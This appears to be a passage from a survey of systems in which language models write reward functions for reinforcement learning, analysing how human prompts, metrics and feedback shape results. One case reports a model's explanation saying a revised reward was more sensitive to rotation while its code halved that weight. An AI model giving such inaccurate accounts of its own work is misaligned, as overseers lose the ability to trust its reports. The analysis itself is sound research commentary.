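In all these systems, people also decide what the trained agent observes. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) introduces LIMEN, a system that leaves this decision to a language model too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a pair of programs, one that turns the simulator's raw state into the agent's observations and one that computes the reward. LIMEN tries 30 pairs in each search, trains agents on them and uses the agents' success rate as F. Jaswal and colleagues then retrained agents with the best pair on ten new seeds.

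When both the reward and the observations could change, the agents succeeded 99%, 99% and 85% of the time on three grid puzzles of increasing difficulty. When only the reward could change, success fell to 19% on the medium puzzle and 1% on the hard one. (The paper's analysis section gives 2% and 4%, but the pattern is the same.) The standard observations in these puzzles are a flattened 7-by-7 view of the grid that does not directly state how objects relate to one another, and no reward made up for that. The pattern was reversed for a robot arm following a moving point. Changing only the observations gave 0% success, changing only the reward gave 70%, and changing both gave 45%.

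These results suggest that well-chosen observations account for some of the success of systems that search only for rewards. However, the 85% figure for the hard puzzle comes from the best search and overstates the typical result. Of five separate searches on that puzzle, two found pairs with success rates of 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%.

LIMEN also compares a full search with an equal number of first attempts, which the Eureka paper does not do. On the medium puzzle, 30 independent first attempts averaged 2.1% success, while the best pair from a 30-step search reached 97%. These figures compare an average with a maximum, but Jaswal and colleagues report that even the best first attempt fell far short on all four tasks they tested. Giving the model access to the raw state was not enough without feedback from F.

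People still write F and document the state. Their documentation gives the model a description of the task, the available fields and the possible actions. In the documentation for a four-legged robot that has to withstand pushes, the goals are to stay upright, return to the starting point and keep its heading. To satisfy F, the robot only has to survive the episode and stray less than 10 centimetres from its base position on average. F does not include heading, so the search does not select for it.

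*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) withholds more information in a related problem. The language model writes a program that predicts how a small world behaves, including its rewards. It sees ten recorded attempts and a list of named, typed fields, such as the agent's position and the object it carries, but no code for the rewards or the effects of actions. Replacing the class names in this list with generic ones had no detectable effect on the programs, but performance fell as the model received less information about what things in the environment mean. The model got the goal from the recorded rewards, which people had defined when they built the games.

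Another option is to replace the code with a description of the environment in words, as the LEARN-Opt system does. This may lose little, since controlled comparisons find no clear benefit from source code on average. But someone still has to choose which variables the reward program can use, and the description has to identify them, because a program that refers to a missing variable crashes.

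## Prompts, templates and example rewards

The variables determine what a reward function can measure, and the rest of the prompt affects how the model uses them. Depending on the system, people write anything in that part from a page of general advice to nearly the whole reward, with a few blanks left for the model.

### Filling in a template

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) leaves the language model the least to do. The system, built at Google DeepMind, calls GPT-4 twice. GPT-4 first completes a hand-written template describing a robot's movement by filling in numbers and picking from lists. It then translates the description into calls to hand-written functions, each of which sets one term of the reward. A planner searches for the movements that score highest, so the system doesn't need to train a policy.

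Every term penalises the gap between some quantity and its target. For opening a drawer, two function calls are enough, and with the default weights they give roughly

R = −5d² − 10(1 − q)²

where d is the distance from the robot's palm to the handle and q is how far the drawer is open, from 0 to 1. People wrote both terms and set the 5 and the 10. The model picks the two terms, names the palm, the handle and the drawer, and sets the target of 1.

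The template even helps the model choose the reward terms. Its first line for this robot has a blank for the object that the palm should move close to, and the model must fill it in. When Yu and colleagues removed the template and had the model write the function calls directly, the model often rewarded an open drawer but left out the term for bringing the hand to the handle. The template for a four-legged robot gives similar help. One of its rules gives the height of the robot's torso when it stands upright on two legs, 0.65 metres, and standing this way is one of the nine test tasks for that robot.

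With this setup, the system handled 90% of 17 tasks. A version in which the model called ready-made movement skills handled 50%. Yu and colleagues list two limitations: the manual work on templates, and goals that are hard to describe in words, such as walking gracefully. None of the standard terms for the robot hand concerns speed or force, so they cannot express a request to open the drawer gently. When the team moved to a real arm, the planner's movements were too violent for the hardware, so they wrote an extra term by hand to penalise fast movement.

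Ma and colleagues rebuilt this system as a baseline for Eureka, using terms from the benchmarks' human-written rewards. Their template for the two-handed tasks has optional lines for two of the benchmark's tasks, opening scissors and stacking one block on another. The baseline still performed worse than Eureka's first round, when both systems had tried the same number of rewards.

The humanoid shows one reason. Its task is to run as fast as possible, but the template only accepts a target speed. The model entered 3.6, so the robot lost reward for running any faster, which led to a normalised score of 0.0.

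### Borrowing from an expert's reward

In Text2Reward, the model writes the whole reward program, but people can supply a worked example. Xie and colleagues assume a library of instructions paired with reward code that experts have checked. For each new task, the system finds the most similar instruction and puts it in the prompt with its code. It excludes the expert reward for the task itself so the model can't copy the answer.

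The example clearly helped on two tasks. Rewards written with an example separated the stages of a task (approach, grasp, lift), while rewards written without one tended to add all the stages together. The example did harm on two other tasks. On a door-opening task, for instance, the model left out the term for the door's movement. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the quality and relevance of the examples.

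The code in their appendix shows how closely the model followed its example. In Lift Cube the robot has to raise a cube, and in Pick Cube it has to carry one to a target position.

| Reward | Bonus for finishing | Bonus for grasping |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, Lift Cube | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Model with an example, Lift Cube | 5 | 1 |
| Expert, Pick Cube | 5 | 1 |
| Model with an example, Pick Cube | 2.25 | 0.25 |

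The numbers have swapped places, and variable names such as `tcp_to_obj_dist` have moved with them. The paper does not name the example used for each task, but in both cases it was almost certainly the other cube task.

The model's Pick Cube reward did better than the expert's. Xie and colleagues note that the two rewards have a similar structure but different weights, and conclude that language models can also tune weights. But the different weights in the table are the ones an expert chose for Lift Cube. The model did adapt the code to a new goal and add a penalty for large actions, but this case is poor evidence that it can tune weights.

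Even without an example, the prompt gives a good deal of advice. It lists the usual parts of a manipulation reward: the distance from gripper to object, the gap between the object's state and its goal, a penalty on actions, and optional constraints. It also recommends rewarding the task in stages. In four of the seven tasks that could use the library, the instruction states when the task is finished. The faucet task, for example, is finished when the handle has turned past a target angle, which is also the success test in the expert's reward. Eureka withholds the code of F from the model, whereas here the instruction describes the test in words.

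### Eureka's tips

Eureka has no templates or example rewards. Its prompt casts the model as a reward engineer and gives it an empty function to show the format. The prompt also suggests squeezing a reward into a fixed range, for example with an exponential. If the model does this to a component, it must include a "temperature", a named number that controls how sharply the component responds. The feedback after each round adds the advice on flat components and zero success rates described earlier, and requires the model to rescale any component that is much larger than the others.

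The effects are visible in the code. In the drawer reward, two of the three terms are exponentials, each with its own temperature of 20. In the first reward for the single hand, the model followed the instruction without any benefit, writing 20 directly into the exponential and then, on the next line, defining a temperature of 20 that the program never uses.

All of these tips are about training, not about what a robot should do or how carefully it should do it, although DrEureka, a follow-up for real robots, adds an instruction about safety. It is unclear how much the tips help. Ma and colleagues did not test Eureka without them, and the 2026 benchmark of 14 methods found no clear benefit from reward-engineering tips.

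Ma and colleagues describe Eureka as free of "task-specific prompting", which is true in one sense. They used the same instructions for all 29 tasks. For the humanoid in the MuJoCo simulator, they changed only a formatting tip so that the model would use a different library for arithmetic. They never adjusted the wording to improve the result on a particular task, which is an advantage over writing a new template for each robot.

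But every prompt also includes a task description, and that is specific to the task by definition. For the nine Isaac Gym tasks it is one short sentence. For the 20 two-handed tasks it is a paragraph, usually from the benchmark's documentation, and some of these paragraphs explain how to do the task:

- To pass an object between two fixed hands, the first hand can't touch the target or roll the object across, so the object "must be thrown up".
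- To open a bottle, one hand should hold the bottle while the other opens the cap.
- For two of the door tasks, pushing is not enough and the hands have to catch the handles.

The hint about throwing saves the model from working out the physics of the scene. F for this task only checks that the object ends up within 0.03 of its target, so the hint adds nothing to the definition of success. The bottle hint is less clear-cut, because F measures only the distance between cap and bottle, and a policy that flung the bottle away from its cap could pass. The description specifies a steadier method so that, according to the documentation, the cap does not fall. This preference is value information, and the model gets it only from the description. Ma and colleagues report no runs without the hints.

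### Starting from a human reward

People can also give Eureka a complete reward for the task. In a separate experiment on several of the two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues took the benchmark's human-written reward, tidied its code, and removed variables it did not need. They then started the search from this reward instead of the model's first round. The results beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried, including tasks where the human reward was poor.

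The kettle revision described earlier came from this experiment. A second example is more revealing. Two hands have to pass an object from one palm to the other, and the human reward was

e^(−(10d + 0.2r))

where d is the object's distance from its target and r is its rotation error in radians. In the training log, r stayed at about 2.2 throughout, which is the average for randomly oriented objects, so the policy had learned nothing about rotation. After one revision, the reward was

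e^(−(12.5d + 0.1r))

and the success rate had gone from 0.33 to 0.64. According to the model's explanation, the new version should be more sensitive to rotation and keeps the distance component as it was. In fact the code halves the weight on rotation and raises the weight on distance by a quarter.

F for this task measures only distance, so the change suits it well. The original reward also gave credit for the object arriving the right way round. Its designers may have cared about orientation, or they may have reused a formula from another task. Either way, nothing in F favored keeping that goal during the search.

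Both revisions use exactly the same variables as the human rewards they replaced. This fits the earlier hypothesis that people know which variables matter but are worse at combining them. Ma and colleagues add that picking variables mostly takes common sense, while combining them takes experience with reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but a human reward contains a structure and weights as well as a list of variables, and any of these could have helped the model. Giving the model only the list would be a better test. The best generated rewards for the touch-sensing hand also used far fewer variables than the human one, which is some evidence against the idea that people know which variables matter.

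### A list of known mistakes

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much such knowledge helps. For the MiniGrid puzzles described in the previous section, they read rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written from a basic prompt and sorted the failures into three types.

| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward flooding | Small payments at every step add up and drown out the reward for finishing |
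| Misunderstood interface | The code confuses the numbers that stand for actions, or uses fields that don't exist |
| Weak shaping | The bonuses are too small to guide the agent; this was rarer and harder to identify |

In one case of flooding, the model's reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting these rewards and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time.

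Wang and colleagues turned the list into a method. The model writes a reward, and an agent trains on it for 500 episodes. The model then gets its code back with the success rate and average reward, a fixed reminder of the three failures, and automatic warnings. For example, a "reward hacking" warning appears if the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. The model can revise the reward up to three times before a full training run of 3,000 episodes.

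They also ran versions with less of the feedback to find out which part mattered. The table gives average success rates, mostly over ten seeds, on the 8-by-8 version of DoorKey and on KeyCorridor.

| Reward | DoorKey-8x8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping, only the reward for finishing | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt from the basic prompt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised with training results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
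| Revised with results and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised with results, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% |

Another attempt with only training results helped little. Adding the fixed list closed about two-thirds of the gap between the third and fifth rows on DoorKey and about four-fifths on KeyCorridor. The gain from the list is statistically clear only on KeyCorridor, and the further gain from the warnings is not clear on either task.

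The warnings may add even less than the table suggests. The earlier test of event descriptions showed that KeyCorridor results vary a lot between runs. In five other, smaller reruns of the full method at its default settings, the average ranged from 35% to 71%, and the fixed list alone did as well as the best of these.

Warnings can also be harmful. Two simulated running and hopping tasks had no success test, so the reported success rate was always zero and the "reward hacking" warning appeared in every round. The model responded by removing parts of the reward that worked. On LavaGap, a small puzzle with a gap to cross, the full method reached 54.4%, compared with 64.4% for agents with no shaping.

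As Wang and colleagues point out, these comparisons are flawed because the single attempt used a basic prompt, while the revisions used the list. So they ran a matched test, giving the model complete documentation and checks against the three failures before its first attempt. The refined version started from the same first reward and added only the feedback. They repeated this with three models.

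| Model | Task | First attempt | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8x8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8x8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8x8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Wang and colleagues corrected for the risk of false positives across the six comparisons, and none remained significant. The strongest sign of a benefit was for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where refinement helped in four of the ten runs and changed nothing in the other six. With only ten runs per comparison, the test can't rule out a moderate benefit. They also tried a small search in the style of Eureka, with the same prompt, number of model calls and training budget but no warnings. It averaged slightly higher than refinement on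 both tasks, but the differences were not significant.

Haiku's first attempts were about 21 points better on both tasks than with the basic prompt. These are separate experiments with a lot of variation between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the results together suggest that much of the benefit came from what the researchers had put in the prompt and was available before any feedback.

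That knowledge was quite specific. The fixed list in the first experiments includes the meanings of particular action numbers, a note that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small, and advice to track progress by position. In one DoorKey run, the model's next reward tracked progress this way, crediting the agent for getting further along the x-axis, and success in the short training run rose from 29% to 67%. The walking-in-circles example also came from DoorKey-8x8, so Wang and colleagues tested the list on a task where they had already seen some of these mistakes. This could explain why their list helped when general tips showed no clear benefit elsewhere.

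None of it is value information, because the environment's own reward already defines success in these puzzles. It is know-how that a better model might not need. Opus 5 did much better than Haiku on its first attempt at KeyCorridor, but both had the checks in their prompts, and Opus 5 was never run without them.

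## Human comments and preferences between rounds

People write success metrics, variable lists and prompts before they see a trained policy. They can also give feedback after watching what a policy does, which suits goals that are hard to put into a fitness function, such as running with a stable gait. Some systems collect comments in ordinary language, others ask people to choose between videos, and some do both.

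### Teaching a humanoid to run

Ma and colleagues tested human comments on Eureka's humanoid, which has to run as fast as possible. The model wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and a person's comment replaced the reward reflection, so the search did not use F. They kept the comments colloquial to show that commenting takes no expertise. The whole search used four comments, totaling fewer than 100 words.

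| Round | What the model put into the reward | What the person reported | What the person asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward speed, with penalties for energy use, joints at their limits and falling | Forward squat jumps | Running |
| 2 | Bonuses for alternating legs and an upright torso; a penalty for having both feet off the ground | A "duck walk": the legs alternate but the torso is very low | Upright running |
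| 3 | A doubled bonus for an upright torso, a bonus for height, and a flat −1 when the torso is too low | Hopping on one foot | Upright running |
| 4 | Penalties for uneven leg use and fast rotation | The low-torso penalty is missing from the code | The penalty back |
| 5 | The low-torso penalty again | | |

The fourth comment is about the code, so somebody who saw only videos could not have made it and would have had to wait for the duck walk to return. The model seems to have had the earlier conversation in its prompt, because its reply mentions the duck walk, but it had still dropped the penalty. It had also dropped the bonus for height, which stayed out because the person didn't ask for it back. Unlike a metric, which applies to every new candidate, a comment works only as long as the model keeps acting on it.

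Some of the new terms do not measure what their labels describe. The rewards refer to quantities by their position in the list of 108 numbers that the policy receives. The positions used for forward speed, torso height and uprightness are correct. But the bonus for "alternating leg movements" compares the first two of 21 joint positions, and nothing in the observation code identifies those joints as legs. The penalty for having both feet off the ground uses two joint forces instead of the force sensor readings, which come later in the list. It also adds up its count over all the simulated robots, so every robot gets the same penalty. A correct version might have hurt the running, since runners do leave the ground with both feet.

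The person nevertheless reported that the legs were now alternating. The upright bonus or luck may have produced this. Comments can steer a search even when the code is wrong, because the person reacts to the behaviour. A good result therefore doesn't show that the model translated the comment correctly.

Besides the comments, the model also had help from a parameter list that almost certainly comes from the simulator's own human-written reward, although Ma and colleagues do not discuss this. All five rewards have the same 16 parameters, including `energy_cost_scale`, `termination_height` and `death_cost`, three names that do not appear in the observation code Eureka normally shows the model. The rewards leave half of the 16 unused, which would be strange if the model had made up the list itself. The functions also decide when an episode ends. Eureka's usual format has no place for this,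 but the human-written reward for pushing blocks printed in the Eureka paper does it too.

If so, the model had access to what the original designers had chosen to penalise, and it received their weights as inputs. Each of the three penalties in its first reward uses a matching parameter. The comments still added information, because no parameter mentions legs or running style. One parameter is called `up_weight`, but the model added a bonus for an upright torso only after the person complained about the squat jumps.

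Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who had not worked on the project two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with comments and one of the best humanoid from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, even though it ran a bit slower and would have scored lower on F.

This is good evidence that forward speed leaves out something people care about. It is weaker evidence for comments as a method, because all 20 students judged the same two videos, each from a single policy. The experiment also lacks an obvious control, a task description that asks for upright running on both legs from the start. If that had worked equally well, the comments would have been a slow way to write a better prompt. Comments may still be useful, though, because few people would think to rule out a duck walk before seeing one.

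### Comments from people who see only the video

In Text2Reward, the user sees a video of the trained policy and its learning curve, but no code. Xie and colleagues give two examples of why an instruction may need a follow-up. A robot told to open a cabinet might pull the edge of the door, and the user can ask it to use the handle, which is less likely to damage the furniture. A robot told to clean up a desk might learn nothing, and the user can tell it to pick up the items and put them in the drawer.

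The cabinet comment is value information. The desk comment is partly value information and partly know-how. Xie and colleagues treat it as know-how because both instructions express the same intent and the second merely breaks the job into steps. But someone who asks for a clean desk may want the papers in a neat pile, so "in the drawer" also specifies the result the person wants. People can give both kinds of information in a single comment without noticing the difference.

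Their experiment on ambiguity used a simulated four-legged "ant" with the instruction to lie down. The trained ant lay the wrong way up. After the user made one comment about which way the torso should face, the model rewrote the reward, and the ant trained on the new reward lay as the user wanted.

The other experiment used comments to try to get a task to work at all. A robot arm had to stack one cube on another and let go. Xie and colleagues took three rewards written with an expert example in the prompt and three written without one, and gave two rounds of comments on each. With the example, the success rate rose from zero to one. Without it, the gain was smaller, so comments seem to work best on a reward that is already nearly right. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves. They followed the rule about not using the code, but knew much more about robot training than the general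 users for whom they designed the system.

### Choosing between videos

Comments show the model what to change but do not rank candidates. *REvolve*, which keeps a population of rewards, uses people both to comment and to compare candidates. In each of seven generations, ten people each watched 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos and picked the better video in each pair or declared a tie, for a total of 1,400 comparisons.

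An Elo system, the method that rates chess players, turns these choices into fitness scores. Every policy starts at 1,500. Before a comparison, policy A's expected result against policy B is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a and b are their current ratings. Afterwards A's rating changes by 32(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two new policies, the winner gains 16 points. If a policy rated 1,400 beats one rated 1,600, it gains about 24, but the favourite would have gained only about 8. People also compare policies from different generations, so old and new rewards share one scale.

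The evaluators tick boxes for aspects of the behaviour they find satisfactory or in need of improvement, and a template turns the ticks into sentences for the model. Comments are quick to give this way, but they are limited to aspects the researchers thought to list, so an evaluator cannot report a "duck walk" if it isn't on the form.

To measure what people add, Hazra and colleagues ran automatic versions of REvolve and Eureka that used a hand-written F and training statistics. A new group of evaluators then compared the best policies from each method.

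| Task | REvolve, with people | REvolve, automatic | Eureka, with people | Eureka, automatic | Expert reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,575 | 1,529 | 1,499 | 1,411 | 1,397 |
| Humanoid running | 1,586 | 1,514 | 1,557 | 1,434 | 1,407 |
| Robot hand opening a door | 1,594 | 1,524 | 1,522 | 1,443 | 1,415 |

The human-guided version won in all six pairings. For REvolve, the rating gaps of 46 to 72 points mean that evaluators should prefer it about 57% to 60% of the time. For Eureka, the larger gaps correspond to 61% to 67%. These gains are useful but not overwhelming, and they may be underestimates because ratings that start equal need many comparisons to spread apart.

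More surprisingly, the human-guided versions also scored higher on the hand-written F, which the automatic versions were selected to maximise. For the humanoid, F is average forward speed, or zero if the robot falls. Hazra and colleagues suggest that such a score gives the model too little information, whereas people's remarks are more detailed. If they are right, much of the feedback was know-how, because it helped the model meet a standard that people had already written down. But the experiment used only two random seeds. The human-guided versions also replaced F with ratings and added remarks to the prompt at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

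Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the template system, report in *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning) that preferences alone can achieve a lot. The model writes six rewards per round for five rounds. In each round, a person picks the best and worst of six videos without writing anything. The model then gets back the rewards for those two videos, with their component values and a summary of how earlier winners differed.

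Picking the best of six takes five comparisons and picking the worst of the other five takes four, so each round takes nine. Five rounds take 45, and choosing the overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49. Older preference methods start with no knowledge of the task and train a separate model to predict people's choices. They can need more than 10,000 comparisons even to teach a robot to press a button.

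For most of their measurements, Yu and colleagues used the benchmark's F in place of a person to choose the best and worst policies. ICPL matched or beat the older methods with less than a thirtieth as many comparisons. When the older methods were limited to 49 comparisons, they failed on most of Eureka's nine Isaac Gym tasks. ICPL also did about as well as methods that show the model the values of F.

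The last result helps show how much information F contributes. Choosing a best and a worst out of six conveys at most log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, so a whole search takes about 27 bits. This is close to the 22 bits in Eureka's choices, but here the model never sees a success rate. The numbers that Eureka prints in its feedback may therefore matter less than the choice of winner, at least when the model can also compare a good reward with a bad one.

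A simulated person never gets tired or changes their mind, and always prefers whatever scores better on F. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the tasks with real participants, and report that ICPL still worked with the participants' much noisier choices. They also added a task without a metric, which was to make the humanoid jump like a real human. With the resulting policy, the humanoid bent both legs and jumped stably. People are hardest to replace for goals like this, because there is no F to simulate their choices.

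### How the work grows with the number of candidates

Searching over many rewards is useful because training runs are cheaper than expert time. This advantage shrinks if a person has to watch every policy. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* argues that this manual effort largely defeats the purpose of an automated search. How quickly the effort grows depends on what people have to do.

| Human task in each round | With K candidates | K = 6 | K = 16 |
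|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on one policy that something else has selected | 1 comment | 1 | 1 |
| Pick the best | K − 1 comparisons | 5 | 15 |
| Pick the best and the worst | 2K − 3 comparisons | 9 | 29 |
| Compare every pair | K(K − 1)/2 comparisons | 15 | 120 |

With Eureka's 16 candidates per round, ICPL would need 149 comparisons instead of 49. At a minute each, they would take two and a half hours, which seems acceptable for a robot that a company plans to sell but excessive for a student project with 29 tasks. REvolve's 1,400 comparisons take between 23 and 31 hours if people watch both videos in full, one after the other. The evaluators also had to be available seven times over roughly two weeks, because one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours to train.

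### What comments added in Gran Turismo

The arrangement that takes the least human effort has a model pick the winning policy and a person comment only on that one. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* built such a system for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and measured what the comments contribute. The benchmark was GT Sophy, a racing agent that beats top human players. Sony's researchers and game designers had refined its reward over time. The task description was deliberately vague: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

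Each search had four rounds. In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, and a filter kept the five that best matched the preferences collected so far. Each of the five trained an agent for a shortened period. GPT-4.1 then compared all ten pairs of agents using video and driving data, and selected a winner. One author watched the winner and wrote a comment, which the prompt for the next round presented as "ground truth" feedback. The final reward then trained new agents for five times as long.

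The filter probably had little effect. In a separate test, it needed about 100 preferences to predict results clearly better than chance, and a full search collects at most 40. So the system in effect trained five rewards per round and had a model choose among them.

The researchers compared three versions, with ten searches each. In one, the model wrote a single reward per round, so there was nothing to select, and the author commented on it. Another ran the full search but replaced the author's comment with a model's description of the winner.

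| | Search with human comments | One candidate with human comments | Search with a model's comments | GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches whose agent met the conduct limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | by definition |
| Searches whose agent placed better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | |
| Best agent's average distance to the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m |

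The agents started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The conduct limits cap the time an agent spends touching other cars and the time it spends off the track. The researchers added the off-track limit after some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. They trained five GT Sophy agents and set each limit at the highest value among them. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

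The search used no metric, but people wrote one for the final grading and based its pass mark on agents trained with an expert reward. An agent shows "good sportsmanship" if it collides no more than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

Replacing the person's comments cut the passes from ten to three. If the comments made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. Keeping the human comments but using a single candidate instead of a full search gave eight passes, and the difference between eight and ten could easily be luck. Human comments with a single candidate also did better than a full search without them, though with ten searches each, that comparison is less certain. The model-only version was more competitive on speed than its three passes suggest, since its best agent finished about as close to the leader as GT Sophy did. It failed mostly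 by driving too roughly or leaving the track.

The model was good at choosing between agents. The researchers asked ten people who knew the game to judge pairs of agents from ten randomly selected rounds. The model agreed with them 74% of the time, and they agreed with one another 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's agreement with them fell to 71% when it had driving data but no video, and to 63% when it had only video.

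But a choice only shows which of five agents is best, and all five may be taking shortcuts. In a comment, a person can say that the winner still isn't good enough and why. This absolute standard is a plausible reason comments mattered so much here. People can also use comments to add a criterion that no existing score contains, as when someone commented that the humanoid's torso was too low, or to settle an ambiguity that nobody had noticed. Somebody would have to rewrite a metric before it could do any of this.

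The experiment does not show that only a person could supply such a standard. The model was prompted to keep its comments objective and not to call any behaviour good or bad, while the author was free to criticise. Replacing the author with the model therefore also removed the criticism, and a model allowed to criticise dirty driving might have done better. The model also worked from descriptions of short clips, which covered at most the first three minutes of a race that could last half an hour.

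The comments came from the author, who knew the game, the reinforcement learning setup and possibly the measures that would decide the final grade. A comment about collisions from someone who knows that collisions affect the grade is close to a hint about F. The study therefore does not show how well an ordinary player's comments would work.

Two other tasks had no expert reward for comparison. The researchers asked for one agent that races in reverse as fast as possible and another that drifts as much as possible, both while otherwise obeying the rules. One search was enough for each task, according to people who watched the results, though the researchers say they can't tell how close to optimal the driving is. A metric for reversing would be fairly easy to write, by measuring progress made while the car points backwards. A metric for drifting would require deciding how far the car must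 slide and how much speed it may lose. The system let the researchers skip that decision and check whether they liked the driving.

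## Replacing the human metric with a model's judgement

In the Gran Turismo experiment, a language model picked the better of two agents almost as reliably as people did, but the search still depended on a person's comments. Other systems use neither human feedback nor the hand-written metric F. A model alone chooses the best policy, using either a metric it writes itself or pictures of the robot.

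### LEARN-Opt: a metric written by the model

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a language model works out a definition from a text. The steps are:

1. A person supplies a description of the system in ordinary language and a one-line goal, such as "Open the cabinet door".
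2. A model lists the system's states and actions by name and writes eight reward functions.
3. The simulator trains a policy on each reward and runs it. LEARN-Opt saves each run as a table of numbers, with a named column for every state and action.
4. A "planner" model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a measurement.
5. A "coder" model turns the proposal into a program that computes the measurement from the tables, and writes a second program that ranks the policies by it.
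6. The planner and coder repeat their work until there are three such rankings. Each ranking votes for one policy, and the majority wins.
7. The first model receives the winning reward and its measurements, and writes eight variations. This continues for five rounds with the same three metrics.

The person's description already contains much of the metric, so in the tasks below the model mostly has to find it in the text. Cardenoso and Caarls, who call the system fully autonomous, put the descriptions together from the documentation of similar robots and the simulator's source code. The cabinet description states four times that the drawer counts as open, or the task as successful, only beyond 0.35. The pole-balancing description defines upright as an angle of zero. The description for a four-legged "ant" that should run forward as fast as possible labels one variable "Forward speed of the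 robot".

To check the results, Cardenoso and Caarls wrote a metric by hand for each of their five tasks. They ran ten searches per task with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and trained new policies on each final reward. The table gives the averages over the ten searches, on random seeds that the searches had not used. In the last column, LEARN-Opt ranked candidates with the hand-written metrics instead of its own.

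| Task and hand-written measure | Simulator's own reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with human metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Drone: distance to target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
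| Cabinet: share of time steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The last two columns are the most useful to compare, because they differ only in the source of the metric. Human metrics made a large difference for the drone and the ant, and little for the humanoid and the cabinet. With human metrics, the standard deviation across searches also fell from 2.50 to 0.41 for the ant and from 0.49 to 0.09 for the drone, so they seem to have prevented some very bad searches. The pole's results were worse with human metrics, but they varied so much that this may be chance.

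On average, every version did worse than the reward that came with the simulator. Cardenoso and Caarls therefore recommend running several searches and keeping the best result. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the simulator's on four of the five tasks, as did the best of Eureka's. But Cardenoso and Caarls used the hand-written metrics to identify the best rewards. Someone without such a metric would not know which of the ten to use. Perhaps the model-written metrics could also be used to choose between searches by vote, but the paper doesn't test this.

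Cardenoso and Caarls also used human metrics to help set up the voting. They took 150 sets of candidates from three of the five tasks and checked how often LEARN-Opt chose the same winner as the hand-written metric. Agreement rose with the number of voters, up to about three, and fell when each voter combined several measurements, so they settled on three voters with one measurement each.

LEARN-Opt's clearest win over Eureka was on the cabinet task. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute this to the inputs, since Eureka received source code that did not connect well with the goal, while LEARN-Opt received a description that explained both. The cabinet measure is slightly odd. According to the description, the simulator resets and closes the drawer once it passes 0.39, so a policy scores best by holding the drawer between 0.35 and 0.39.

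### RDA: a judge that looks at the robot

A table of numbers may not reveal that a robot is doing its task in a strange way. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that has to push a package to a destination. Eureka's policy threw the package there, which passes the success test. The paper's system, RDA, uses a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, to catch such behaviour.

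RDA starts from an instruction, which in the package task is for the humanoid to walk to the box, place both hands behind it and push it smoothly without losing its balance. GPT-5 receives this instruction with the environment code and a picture of the scene, and splits the task into seven subtasks. The third is "Place both hands on the rear face of the box, establishing firm contact". GPT-5 then writes eight rewards, each a weighted sum of components that follow the subtasks.

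RDA trains a policy on each reward and records three runs of each policy. The model judge, also GPT-5, sees 20 frames at a time, together with the reward code and the value of each reward component. It grades every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives a reason. If the robot fails a subtask, the judge should treat the later ones as failed too, unless the evidence clearly shows otherwise. RDA averages the grades over subtasks and runs and selects the policy with the highest average.

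Lee and colleagues report one run in which the humanoid crouched and leaned on the box with its upper body. Five of the seven grades were 0.5 and two were 1, for an average of 0.64. GPT-5 then rewrote the third subtask to require both palms flat on the box throughout. The revised reward multiplies the credit for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with the torso earns little.

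This worked well. The package was already reaching its destination in the early rounds, but the policy's rating for following the instruction was only 0.30. By the end of the search it had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. In an ablation averaged over this task and one with a charger, adding the visual analysis to Eureka's loop raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks raised the rating by only another 0.02, but it increased the success rate from 0.83 to 1.

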